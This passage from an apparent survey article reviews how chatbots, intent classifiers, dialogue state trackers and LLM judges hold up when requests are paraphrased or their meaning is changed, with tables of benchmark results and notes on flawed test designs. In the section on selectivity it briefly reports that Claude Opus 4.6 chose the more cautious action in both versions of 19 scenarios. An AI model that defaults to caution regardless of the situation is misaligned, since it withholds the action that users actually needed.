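|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 points | Not established |
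| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 points | Not established |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its verdict. Most changes were between adjacent ratings. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. This was still the largest of the four, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

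The last column of the table allows for similarities between judges from the same company. Seven of the 25 judges came from one company, and models that share training data and methods probably share weaknesses. Treating all 25 as independent would have made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times too small, and all four losses would have appeared clearly above 2 points. Treating five paraphrases of one request as five independent items causes the same problem.

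The researchers chose the 2-point threshold because showing that the loss is greater than zero proves very little. Suppose a judge gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Two runs agree with probability Σpₖ² if both use one wording, Σqₖ² if both use the other, and Σpₖqₖ if they use one each. Subtracting the average repeat agreement from the agreement between wordings gives

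expected ΔJSS = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

This is negative whenever the wording changes the probabilities, even slightly, so with enough data almost any judge would show a statistically significant loss.

### Why very noisy results are hard to read

Measuring the loss relative to repeat agreement can also make an unreliable judge look stable. Suppose a rewording makes a judge switch from always answering YES on an item to always answering NO. Repeat agreement is 100 percent and agreement between wordings is 0, so the loss is 100 points. If the judge is noisy and answers YES 60 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under the other, repeat agreement is 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²) and agreement between wordings is 48 percent (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The loss is only 4 points, although the wording still determines which answer is more likely.

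For example, one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave coherence verdicts that agreed 62.8 percent of the time across wordings and 63.0 percent of the time with the same wording. The loss was only 0.2 points, but the model rated the same summary differently more than a third of the time even when the wording stayed the same. The verdicts of Meta's much older Llama 3.1 8B agreed 100 percent of the time with the same wording, but it lost 33.2 points when the wording changed.

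Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report, but do not interpret, any result with a repeat agreement below 0.90. This rule excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that had enough data for a score. They set the limit after a pilot run in which a wrong setting reduced repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect of wording. They acknowledge that the rule is not neutral, because repeat agreement is also one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Without the rule, the average loss would be 15.8 points instead of 18.1 on coherence and 3.9 instead of 3.4 on relevance, but their conclusions would be the same.

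Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable words, does not guarantee high repeat agreement. Of the 25 judges, 24 ran at temperature zero, yet repeat agreement ranged from 63 to 100 percent. Repeat agreement can also depend on the software around the model. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it items in batches of 50, repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent, and the measured loss from rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. Testers should measure repeat agreement in the same software that customers will use.

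High agreement is not evidence of accuracy either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for evaluating a response to a health question, so the verdict should have reversed too. It reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases with the language model Gemma and 32.2 percent with Llama. If a judge's verdicts depend little on its instructions, they will be stable when someone rewords those instructions.

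Meaning-changing edits also need a control, and agreement between repeated runs may not be enough. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined tests that change one detail of a prompt to see whether it affects a model's output. Of the 14 comparisons that were significant against repeated runs of the same prompt, 12 were not significant against paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference. Still, if harmless rewording changes the output as often as adding "don't" does, the tester has little evidence that the system responded to the negation.

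### Faults in the test itself

JudgeSense is a corrected version of a benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after reviewers found serious faults. In the earlier version:

- The researchers had typed its 75 items directly into the program but described them as coming from established benchmarks.
- The correct option always came first in tasks with two options, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. Most judges had an agreement of 100 percent on these tasks.
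- One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so that "NO" meant it was accurate. A judge that answered both versions correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself.

The reversed question was not a paraphrase. When it was included, every judge changed its verdict at nearly the same rate. Different models are unlikely to share exactly the same weakness, so the researchers traced the problem to the instruction. They also withdrew their conclusion, based on three models from one company, that the task mattered more than the choice of judge.

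Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new faults. The program assigned instructions to items in a fixed order, while the items alternated between true and false statements, so the pair of instructions revealed the answer. Some responses in the preference task had contradictory labels because people had preferred them in one comparison and rejected them in another. And when the researchers removed items to stop judges from choosing the longer response, they left one group of items much easier than the other.

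They found these problems by asking what score a program could get without understanding, for example by always choosing A or the longer option. A tester can check a dialogue test the same way by scoring an imaginary bot that cancels after every message.

JudgeSense checked automatically that paired instructions asked for the same set of answers and did not reverse the question, but no independent person confirmed that the two instructions in all 40 pairs meant the same thing. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from small differences in meaning.

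### Right answers that the scorer marks wrong

A scorer can create an accuracy gap even when the system has none. Suppose the correct response to "Cancel my order" is "Your order has been cancelled", and the shop bot answers a paraphrase with "I've stopped the kettle from shipping." A program that checks for the word "cancelled" would count this as a failure, even though the customer got what they wanted.

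Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording arises in this way. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the instructions that differed in wording and in format, such as whether the answer options had letters or numbers. They scored the responses both by conventional methods and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the correct answer and decided whether each response matched it.

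For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options and did not read a written response at all. On one set of school science questions, this put the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 at anywhere from 25 to 90 percent, depending on the instructions. The standard deviation across the 12 versions was 28 points, compared with only 0.5 points when Gemini did the scoring. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under Gemini, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

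The ranking of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this by a rank correlation, which is 1 if two versions of the instructions put the models in the same order. For the four open models on the science questions, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with Gemini. On harder, graduate-level questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the rankings were still quite unstable. For mathematics problems, Gemini and a conventional program that recognised equivalent expressions both gave correlations of 0.96. The problem is therefore poor answer matching, which can be fixed without a language model.

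Hua and colleagues also had people check the responses to 50 questions from each set under all 12 versions. For 73 percent of the questions, the responses were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers took this as evidence that wording has little effect, but correctness changed at least once for the other 27 percent. Average accuracy can stay stable despite such changes if gains and losses cancel out, as they nearly do in the 100-item example. The results are strong evidence that bad scoring exaggerated the changes in accuracy, but they do not show that individual answers were insensitive to the instructions.

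A judge model can also be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues' work as a reason for measuring this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent instructions led to different majority verdicts on two of ten questions for one judge and three of ten for another. The sample is very small, but a larger study also suggests that judges are sensitive to wording.

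In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models with five versions of each instruction. For dialogue, one version asked whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two sets of verdicts. On four questions about dialogue quality, average kappa was between 0.26 and 0.39. It was 0.89 when judges received identical instructions five times, and 0.80 for people given the reworded instructions.

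Rewording the judge's instructions could also change which system appeared best. When judges scored the correctness of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third among four models, depending on the wording. But on one set of everyday conversations, the ranking never changed. Some of the instructions may have differed slightly in meaning, since people rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

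These findings weaken Hua and colleagues' argument but don't overturn it. Their judge only had to decide whether a response matched a known answer, which leaves less room for interpretation than rating a conversation. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the scores on the science questions, though this didn't test the effect of rewording the judge's instructions. When people checked the answers, most were consistent across all 12 versions.

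For the shop bot, a tester can avoid much of the problem by checking whether the order is cancelled in the database, though comparing a tool call's arguments character by character can reintroduce it. If the test has to score written replies, the tester should use the same judge instructions for originals and paraphrases, and have people check a sample of the verdicts for both.

### Missing labels in conversational search

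Scoring search systems raises a similar problem, which better text matching can't solve. *ECAsT* examined TREC CAsT, an annual competition in which systems find passages that answer questions in a conversation. Assessors can't read the whole collection, so they label only passages that the competing systems have found. The scoring program treats every unlabelled passage as irrelevant. A reworded question can lead a system to a good passage that no competitor found, and the system gets no credit for it.

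The researchers replaced each question in the 2020 competition with a random paraphrase three times. They scored the results by NDCG@3, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top of a system's first three results. Only 2 percent of the top three passages for the original questions had no label. For paraphrases, the share was about 18 percent when the questions were self-contained ("Why doesn't honey spoil?") and 24 percent when they depended on earlier turns ("Why doesn't it spoil?").

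The researchers then labelled the missing passages themselves and calculated the scores again. The table shows the average for the three sets of paraphrases.

| Questions | Labels | Originals | Paraphrases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Official only | 0.600 | 0.472 | 0.128 |
| Self-contained | With new labels | 0.598 | 0.513 | 0.085 |
| Dependent on earlier turns | Official only | 0.480 | 0.381 | 0.099 |
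| Dependent on earlier turns | With new labels | 0.476 | 0.396 | 0.080 |

The figures in *ECAsT* only partly support its conclusion that incomplete labels caused the drop. The new labels closed about a third of the gap for self-contained questions and a fifth for the others. Of the newly labelled passages, about half for self-contained questions and about 70 percent for the others were irrelevant, so the scoring program had often correctly given them no credit.

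The search system may have handled the new wordings worse, but some paraphrases also changed the question. One of the published rewordings of "Why doesn't honey spoil?" is "Does honey spoil?" A passage stating only that honey doesn't spoil would answer the reworded question, but the researchers judged the new passages against the original.

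## How accuracy changed in intent classifiers and state trackers

Most direct measurements of how rewording affects intent classifiers and state trackers date from 2018 to 2022 and used systems that are small by today's standards. The reported drops range from about 3 points to more than 50. Some of this variation reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from the choice of paraphrases and score. Newer work on the same tasks rarely includes a paraphrase test.

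### An airline bot and its synonyms

Ruane, Faure and colleagues (2018), in *BoTest*, proposed testing a bot by altering inputs that it already handles correctly. Testers then know the right response to each altered input without labelling it again. They demonstrated the idea on ChitChatBot, a simple bot for casual conversation. A year later, Guichard and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used it to test the airline bot described earlier. Their synonym generator worked in three steps:

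1. It looked up the content words of a request in WordNet and replaced one word at a time, adjusting the grammar where necessary. "Is my flight leaving as scheduled?" became "is my flight departing as scheduled?" This produced about 50 candidates per request.
2. It gave each candidate six scores. For example, one was the probability of the sentence according to a language model, and another was the number of web pages a search engine found for it. A third depended on whether the synonym turned up when software translated the request into French and back.
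3. It combined the scores and discarded candidates below a threshold. The researchers had tuned the weights and the threshold to match the judgements of fluent English speakers.

For informal wordings, the generator took synonyms marked as informal in the Oxford thesaurus, such as "scrap" for "cancel".

Four native or near-native speakers then judged 60 paraphrases that had passed the filter:

| | Generic synonyms (45) | Informal synonyms (15) |
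|---|---|---|
| Accepted by all four judges | 16% | 20% |
| Accepted by a majority | 27% | 40% |
| Accepted by at least one judge | 56% | 53% |

Even by the most lenient count, nearly half of the generated paraphrases were unusable. The researchers gave up on full automation and had people pick the valid paraphrases from the ten best candidates for each request. Without this filtering, many of the generator's mistakes would have counted as errors by the bot.

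The bot's poor results on cancellations look different when compared with its results on the other five intents. The table gives the bot's recall for each intent, which is the percentage of requests with that intent that it recognised. The paraphrases are rewordings of the ten requests per intent that the bot was trained on.

| Intent | New survey requests | Generic synonyms | Informal synonyms |
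|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Cancel a flight | 80 | 55 | 26 |
| Change a flight | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Check a time | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Check the weather | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Find a flight | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 85 | 87 | 88 |

On average, the bot did slightly better on the paraphrases than on new requests from the survey, because each paraphrase differed from a training request by only one word, while a new request could differ in every word. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that synonyms did no harm.

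The failed cancellations contained verbs such as "delete", "nix" and "axe". Requests to change a flight failed when they contained "switch", "shift" or "alter". The bot labelled many of the failed cancellations as bookings, so only 48 percent of the messages it labelled as bookings in the informal set were bookings. The few training requests probably contained few verbs for cancelling, and apart from the verb, "I want to axe my flight" looks much like "I want to book my flight".

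Whether these tests are fair depends on what the tester wants to know. Guichard and colleagues wanted to avoid requests that a human agent wouldn't understand. By that standard, "delete my flight" is fair because any airline clerk would understand it. The researchers also point out that non-native speakers may well phrase it this way. "Switch my flight" is fairer still because it is ordinary English. A clerk would also understand "axe my flight", but hardly anyone would type it.

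The 26 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the bot depended on familiar verbs. It doesn't reliably measure how often the bot would fail customers, because it partly reflects how many colourful synonyms for "cancel" the thesaurus lists, each of which adds a test request.

The original requests behind these paraphrases were also in the bot's training data. To avoid this, the researchers ran a second test with paraphrases of survey requests that the bot had recognised without being trained on them. For cancellations, robustness (the share of these paraphrases that the bot also recognised) was 72 percent with generic synonyms and 36 percent with informal ones. The weakness remained, although these figures come from only about eight original requests.

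### Training on the paraphrases

An obvious fix is to add the paraphrases to the training data. Guichard and colleagues compared this with adding 15 more survey requests per intent. The table gives percentages, with recall averaged over the six intents.

| Training data | Robustness for cancellations, generic | Robustness for cancellations, informal | Recall on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
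| Original ten requests per intent | 72 | 36 | 82 |
| With 15 more survey requests per intent | 87 | 52 | 88 |
| With paraphrases of the original ten | 91 | 95 | 78 |

The paraphrases almost removed the weakness, but they did not help with ordinary requests. Recall on those requests fell for three intents and stayed the same for the other three. For requests to check a time, it fell from 83 to 67 percent. Fifteen real requests per intent helped more than the paraphrases, even though most intents had more than 15 paraphrases (cancelling had 80).

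The 95 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because the same generator produced the training and test paraphrases. Although the test sentences were new, their key words, such as "axe" and "nix", had probably appeared in the training data.

*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study from Amazon, found a gain on real messages. It fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B to identify the intent of a customer's opening message. The 13,000 training messages came from chats with human agents, but the test messages came from chats with bots, where people write less politely and less grammatically. Another language model rewrote the training messages in two styles, one terse ("paris next month. flights hotels?") and one formal.

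Compared with training on the original messages, training on only the terse versions lowered accuracy by 2.6 percent, and training on only the formal ones lowered it by 1.8 percent. Training on all three sets together raised it by 2.9 percent. The study gives only relative changes because the data are private. Surprisingly, the terse versions did not help by themselves, even though they were supposed to resemble what people type to bots. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than matching a particular style. That may be right, but the combined set was also three times as large.

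Rewriting customers' messages to resemble the classifier's training data, without changing the classifier, lowered accuracy by 1.9 percent, probably because the rewriting sometimes removed details that the classifier needed.

### Paraphrases written from dialogue acts

Swapping single words leaves most of a sentence intact. Liu and colleagues wanted larger changes, so their toolkit, LAUG, generates each paraphrase from the original sentence's labels instead of its wording. The labels form a dialogue act, which lists what the user is doing in a turn, such as asking about a train with Cambridge as the destination and 20:45 as the arrival time.

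The language model SC-GPT turns the act into a sentence. A star in the act marks the topic as new to the conversation, so that the model writes a self-contained request, such as "I'm looking for a train that is going to Cambridge". Without the star, it may write "Yes, to Cambridge", as if the user had already mentioned a train. A program then restores any slot values the model has altered and discards sentences with missing or extra information.

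The resulting paraphrases changed 74 percent of the words on average. Annotators checked 1,000 of them and judged that 97.1 percent kept the original meaning and 97.7 percent had the right labels. The acceptance rate was far higher than for the airline bot's synonyms, even though the paraphrases changed much more of the wording. The model starts from input such as "destination: Cambridge", so it has no verb to replace with the wrong synonym.

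The researchers tested five models on MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 written conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and similar topics. They scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall R (the share of the right labels that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a model that finds both correct labels in a turn but adds a wrong one still gets an F1 of 0.8, or 80 out of 100, because its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1.

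| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Change | Paraphrases, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.33 | 87.20 | −4.13 | 88.04 |
| BERT | 93.40 | 88.51 | −4.89 | 89.45 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 88.95 | −4.33 | 89.71 |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 87.40 | −3.57 | 89.53 |
| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 88.23 | −3.30 | 89.92 |

MILU and CopyNet had no language-model pretraining, and ToD-BERT is a version of BERT with additional pretraining on dialogues. The pretrained models scored higher on the paraphrases, but pretraining did not consistently reduce the drop in accuracy, and BERT's drop was the largest. On Frames, a dataset with about an eighth as many training conversations, the five models dropped by between 4.3 and 6.4 points.

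BERT's accuracy was about 5 points lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. Its error rate rose from 6.6% to 11.5%, an increase of about three quarters.

For the extra training, the researchers doubled the data by adding altered copies. A quarter of the copies were paraphrases, and the rest had word-level changes, speech-recognition errors or hesitations. BERT regained less than 1 of the 4.9 points it had lost on paraphrases, compared with 7.5 of the 11 points it had lost on speech-recognition errors. When the researchers left paraphrases out of the extra data, BERT's score on paraphrases went back to 88.62, so the small gain came from the added paraphrases.

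Speech recognisers repeat some of their mistakes, so a model can learn them, but people can reword a request in many more ways. On the spoken requests from real people, the researchers attributed 21 of BERT's errors to varied language before the extra training and 20 after it.

LAUG's paraphrases may also be too easy. SC-GPT, which wrote them, was trained on MultiWOZ conversations, so its sentences probably resemble the MultiWOZ sentences that the tested models were also trained on.

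### A ranking that reversed

*Know Thy Strengths* corrected some of the labels in LAUG's MultiWOZ paraphrases, then used the paraphrases and its toolkit, CheckDST, to compare two designs of state tracker. Trackers of the first design mark the words in the conversation that contain a slot value and copy them, or keep a value from the previous state. These are TripPy, which uses BERT, and ConvBERT-DG, which is TripPy with a version of BERT that had more pretraining on conversations. The other trackers generate the whole state word by word.

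| Tracker | Design | Joint goal accuracy | Consistent accuracy, paraphrases | Consistent accuracy, unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Copies | 62.3 | 36.2 | 16.5 |
| ConvBERT-DG | Copies | 62.0 | 35.9 | 16.2 |
| BART-DST | Writes | 52.5 | 43.0 | 9.8 |
| SOLOIST | Writes | 54.8 | 44.5 | 10.7 |
| MUPPET-DST | Writes | 54.9 | 45.4 | 7.8 |

TripPy scored 7.5 points higher than SOLOIST on the usual benchmark, but SOLOIST scored 8.3 points higher on consistent accuracy, which requires the right state in both wordings. Robustness, the share of a tracker's correct turns that stayed correct after rewording, was 58 percent for TripPy and 81 percent for SOLOIST.

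When the researchers replaced names with scrambled versions, such as "mbadgceir" for "Cambridge", trackers that copy names did better than trackers that write them out. A copying tracker only has to find the name, while the other kind has to reproduce a string it has never encountered. BART-DST, for example, shortened the restaurant name "osdi jkal" to "osjkal". The test is harsh because real new names are usually more pronounceable. The researchers chose scrambled names because the more realistic alternatives had appeared in some of the trackers' pretraining data.

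The reason copying trackers perform so badly on paraphrases is less clear. The researchers call the result surprising and do not isolate a cause. TripPy depends on its own previous state for older information, so one misread paraphrase early in a conversation may cause errors in all later turns. The writing trackers reread the whole conversation at each turn, so they may recover.

The researchers also saved TripPy and BART-DST at many points during training and tested every version. After the first two passes through the data, joint goal accuracy kept rising, while consistent accuracy levelled off or fell. Developers normally keep the version with the highest accuracy on validation data, but these results suggest that it may not be the most robust one.

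They then tried to build a tracker with better all-round results by training BART on eight other language tasks, including some that involve recognising paraphrases, before training it to track states. Joint goal accuracy rose from 52.5 to 55.7 percent, and consistent accuracy on paraphrases rose from 43.0 to 46.1 percent. These are useful gains, but robustness barely changed, rising from 82 to 83 percent, so the tracker remained almost as sensitive to wording as before.

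### Why one study found a drop of 5 points and another 26

BERT's score fell 5 points on LAUG's paraphrases, while the score of TripPy, which is built on BERT, seems to have fallen 26 points on nearly the same sentences. The two models are used for different tasks, but much of the difference comes from how they are scored.

F1 gives credit for each correct label in the current turn. Joint goal accuracy gives credit only if every slot value since the start of the conversation is right. Suppose a tracker gets each slot right 93.4 percent of the time in the original wording and 88.5 percent of the time in a paraphrase, and that its errors are independent. (F1 isn't strictly a probability, so this is only an illustration.)

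| Slots in the state | Whole state right, original | Whole state right, paraphrase | Accuracy gap | Right in both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 4.9 points | 82.7% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 69.3% | 12.2 points | 56.5% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 16.8 points | 38.6% |

With five slots, the same weakness produces an accuracy gap of 17 points instead of 5. If the tracker must get both wordings right, the apparent loss grows to 32.5 points, from 71.1 to 38.6 percent. A real tracker would lose less because it tends to fail on the same difficult turns in both wordings.

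TripPy's 26 points are therefore the share of turns that it got right in the original wording and wrong in the paraphrase, not an accuracy gap. It also got 37.7 percent of the original turns wrong, and it may have got some of those right after rewording. The comparison of trackers doesn't list accuracy on the paraphrases. TripPy's could be between 36.2 percent and 73.9 percent based on the published figures, although the upper end is very unlikely.

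*RADDLE* provides evidence that errors spread through a conversation. It replaced a growing share of the test data with crowd workers' paraphrases and measured SOLOIST's joint goal accuracy on each topic:

| Share of test data reworded | Attractions | Trains | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 60.5% | 29.1% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 53.4% | 25.7% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 22.2% | 50.9% |
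| 80% | 42.6% | 45.0% | 22.1% | 51.0% |

Rewording 10 percent of the data lowered SOLOIST's accuracy by 10.7 points on attractions and 11.4 on restaurants. If rewording a turn affected accuracy only on that turn, the loss could not exceed about 10 points. The loss was probably larger because a value SOLOIST missed in a reworded turn was still missing from the state in later turns. This would also explain why rewording most of the remaining data reduced accuracy comparatively little further.

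*PSSAT* (2022) extracted RADDLE's paraphrases to test slot filling one message at a time. Its baseline, which had no special training for varied input, fell 8.3 points, from an F1 of 95.8 to 87.5. SOLOIST lost 12.9 points of joint goal accuracy on RADDLE's full set of paraphrases. The models and training data also differed, but the direction of the difference fits the calculation above.

RADDLE also measured success, which matters more to customers than either score. It is the share of conversations in which the system offered something suitable and supplied all the information requested. With 80 percent of the data reworded, success fell from 53 to 34 percent for restaurants, but only from 68 to 65 percent for trains, although accuracy on trains had dropped by 15 points. Apparently many of the tracking errors on trains did not affect whether the conversation succeeded.

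The systems in RADDLE had far less training data than those in CheckDST, so RADDLE's low accuracies are not comparable with CheckDST's. The two papers also used different versions of SOLOIST, with RADDLE's built on GPT-2 and CheckDST's on BART.

Researchers have proposed more lenient scores for state tracking. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) cites complaints that joint goal accuracy is too strict, and reports an F1 for slots alongside it. But lenient scores can hide serious faults. *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024) criticises slot accuracy, which also counts slots that are correctly empty. If a system has 30 slots and the user has filled five, a tracker that misses two of the five still scores 28 out of 30, or 93 percent.

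An all-or-nothing score makes sense for a booking, where one wrong date makes the whole booking wrong. For a search that the user can refine, F1 is probably closer to the user's experience. Either way, testers should use the same score for accuracy on the originals and the paraphrases, and report consistent accuracy separately.

### Newer classifiers and trackers

Developers can now ask a general language model to choose the intent without any training examples. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared this approach with older ones. On the flight requests in ATIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right intent 84.1 percent of the time. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was right 95.9 percent of the time after fine-tuning on ATIS, and a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words was right 95.2 percent of the time.

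Counting words is enough to score 95 percent on ATIS, so a high score there isn't evidence that a system does anything more. About 71 percent of the test requests also have the same intent. The language model scored lower partly because the dataset has awkward combined labels, such as one for requests about both a flight and a fare. On the 150 intents of CLINC150, where the test also included unsupported requests, word counting scored 80.9 percent, RoBERTa 89.1 and Claude 88.5.

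Rodrigues and Vas tested the word-counting classifier and Claude on 120 requests that they had converted to speech, mixed with noise and transcribed again. Between clean speech and the loudest noise, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 80.0 percent and Claude's from 98.3 to 92.5 percent. A garbled transcript can lack a keyword, just as a paraphrase can, so the result suggests that Claude depends less on single words. The study did not include paraphrases, so it doesn't show how either system would handle a fluent request in unfamiliar words.

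Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, padded banking requests with greetings, polite phrases and off-topic remarks. Their best classifier for clean requests, built on the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, scored an F1 of 90.8, and the same design scored 90.0 on padded requests. However, the classifiers for padded requests seem to have been trained on padded requests too, so the result does not show how well they handle a kind of wording absent from their training data.

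Language models have also changed state tracking, because many now search a database directly from the conversation without first writing down a state. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight such models. One test used pairs of conversations that mention the same two values and differ only in a final cue about which one applies, so each pair is a meaning-changing edit. The share of pairs in which a model chose correctly both times ranged from 2.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

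When a user changed a value, both the old and the new value could still be read from the smaller models' internal representations, and both still influenced the search. After "Make that Saturday", a model may therefore have registered Saturday and still search for Friday. The study did not test reworded requests with the same meaning, so it does not show whether the larger models are also steadier under paraphrase.

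The closest recent counterpart to the older paraphrase tests comes from computer networking. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, tested ten open language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models had to turn an operator's request, such as to run a program on a machine with at least 2 GB of memory, into a list of exact requirements, a task much like slot filling. A requirement counted as correct only if every part was right, including the number and the unit.

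A language model reworded each of the 716 requests in three ways. One version added background remarks around a lightly reworded request, another reordered and rephrased the request, and the third turned it into a hurried list with typos. A person checked the rewordings of 100 requests and agreed with 95 percent of them.

Rewording made the lists of requirements less accurate. The test also included 195 requests that the models should have refused, such as ambiguous or self-contradictory ones. The best model refused 191 of these in their original wording. Ahmed and colleagues examined 16 combinations of model and instructions among the best performers, and rewording made refusals less frequent in 15 of them, by as much as 18.8 points. A test of only valid requests would have missed this drop. The rewordings also added remarks and typing mistakes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of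 paraphrasing.

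## Finding which cue the system relies on

Paraphrases alone can't expose a bot that cancels the order after every message, so testers also need edits that change the meaning. With both kinds of edit, testers can often work out what the output depends on.

### Reading the two tests together

Suppose a customer has one open order that has not shipped. The original message is "Cancel my order", the paraphrase is "I don't want it any more", and the meaning-changing edit is "Don't cancel my order". The output should stay the same after the paraphrase and change after the edit.

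| | Output changes after the edit | Output stays the same after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Output stays the same after the paraphrase** | The system follows this difference in meaning, or a cue that happens to go with it | The system ignores the message, or relies on something that all three versions share, such as a name |
| **Output changes after the paraphrase** | The system reacts to almost any change of wording, or its output is noisy | The system relies on something that the paraphrase removed and the edit kept, such as a keyword |

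The keyword bot belongs in the bottom right cell, because it does nothing after "I don't want it any more" but cancels after "Don't cancel my order". The bot that always cancels belongs in the top right. A bot that recognises only the exact sentence "Cancel my order" belongs in the bottom left.

A result in the top left is encouraging but doesn't prove understanding. A bot that cancels the order unless the first word is "don't" would land there, even though it would also cancel when a customer asks "Where is my order?" Testers therefore need to try several different edits of each request. They also need to check that a changed output is correct, since a bot could respond to "Don't cancel my order" by cancelling a different one.

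Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call a system oversensitive if it treats sentences with the same meaning as different, and overly stable if it treats sentences with different meanings as the same. They tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a paragraph, and added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. If the question was where Tesla moved in 1880, the added sentence might be about where Tadakatsu moved in 1881. The systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, apparently because they relied on matching words to find the relevant sentence.

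Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, give a simple score for meaning-changing edits. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but a model that always recommends driving also gets it right. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the right answer is to walk. Their score, selectivity, is

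S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often the model chooses an action when it is right, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action after an edit has made it wrong. A model that always gives one reply scores 0.

The table shows four of the ten models they tested on 100 such pairs, using versions available in July 2026.

| | Chose the action when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong | Selectivity |
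|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten on the unedited questions but fourth on the pairs. In 19 scenarios it usually chose the more cautious action in both versions, and it made no consistent mistakes in the other direction. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

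### A model that overlooked "don't"

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) applied both kinds of change to dialogue systems. One of these systems was VHRED, a neural network that generates replies word by word and was trained on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

They altered the test messages in seven ways. Five were supposed to leave the right reply unchanged. These included replacing phrases with entries from the PPDB 2.0 paraphrase database and rewriting whole messages with a paraphrasing network. The other two changed the meaning by negating the first verb or swapping a word for its antonym, such as "uninstall" for "install".

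VHRED's replies were scored against the reply a person gave in the original chat. Activity F1 measures agreement on technical verbs such as "download", and entity F1 on technical nouns such as "root". Both scores are low even for unaltered messages, probably because a support chat can sensibly continue in many ways.

| Change to the messages | Activity F1 | Entity F1 | Should the scores fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
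| None | 5.94 | 3.52 | |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 | 3.42 | No |
| Common words dropped | 5.49 | 3.44 | No |
| Grammar errors added | 5.60 | 3.09 | No |
| Phrases replaced from PPDB | 5.38 | 3.18 | No |
| Paraphrases generated | 4.25 | 2.48 | No |
| First verb negated | 6.06 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 5.85 | 3.56 | Yes |

VHRED lost more than a quarter of its activity score on generated paraphrases but nothing on negated messages. The second result is a failure rather than a sign of robustness, because the score measures agreement with a person's reply to the original message. That reply is usually wrong once the user says the opposite, so a system that responds to the negation should write something else, and its score should fall.

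In one example, a user suggested reinstalling GRUB, the program that starts the operating system. VHRED replied that it had a Windows XP partition and wanted to install Ubuntu. When Niu and Bansal changed the message to suggest not reinstalling GRUB, VHRED gave exactly the same reply.

The two results are not directly comparable, because the generated paraphrases changed far more of the text than adding one "not" did. Some also changed the meaning. For example, the network turned "any idea on options to fix?" into a statement that the other person doesn't know about options to fix. Crowd workers rated the paraphrases 3.26 out of 5 on average.

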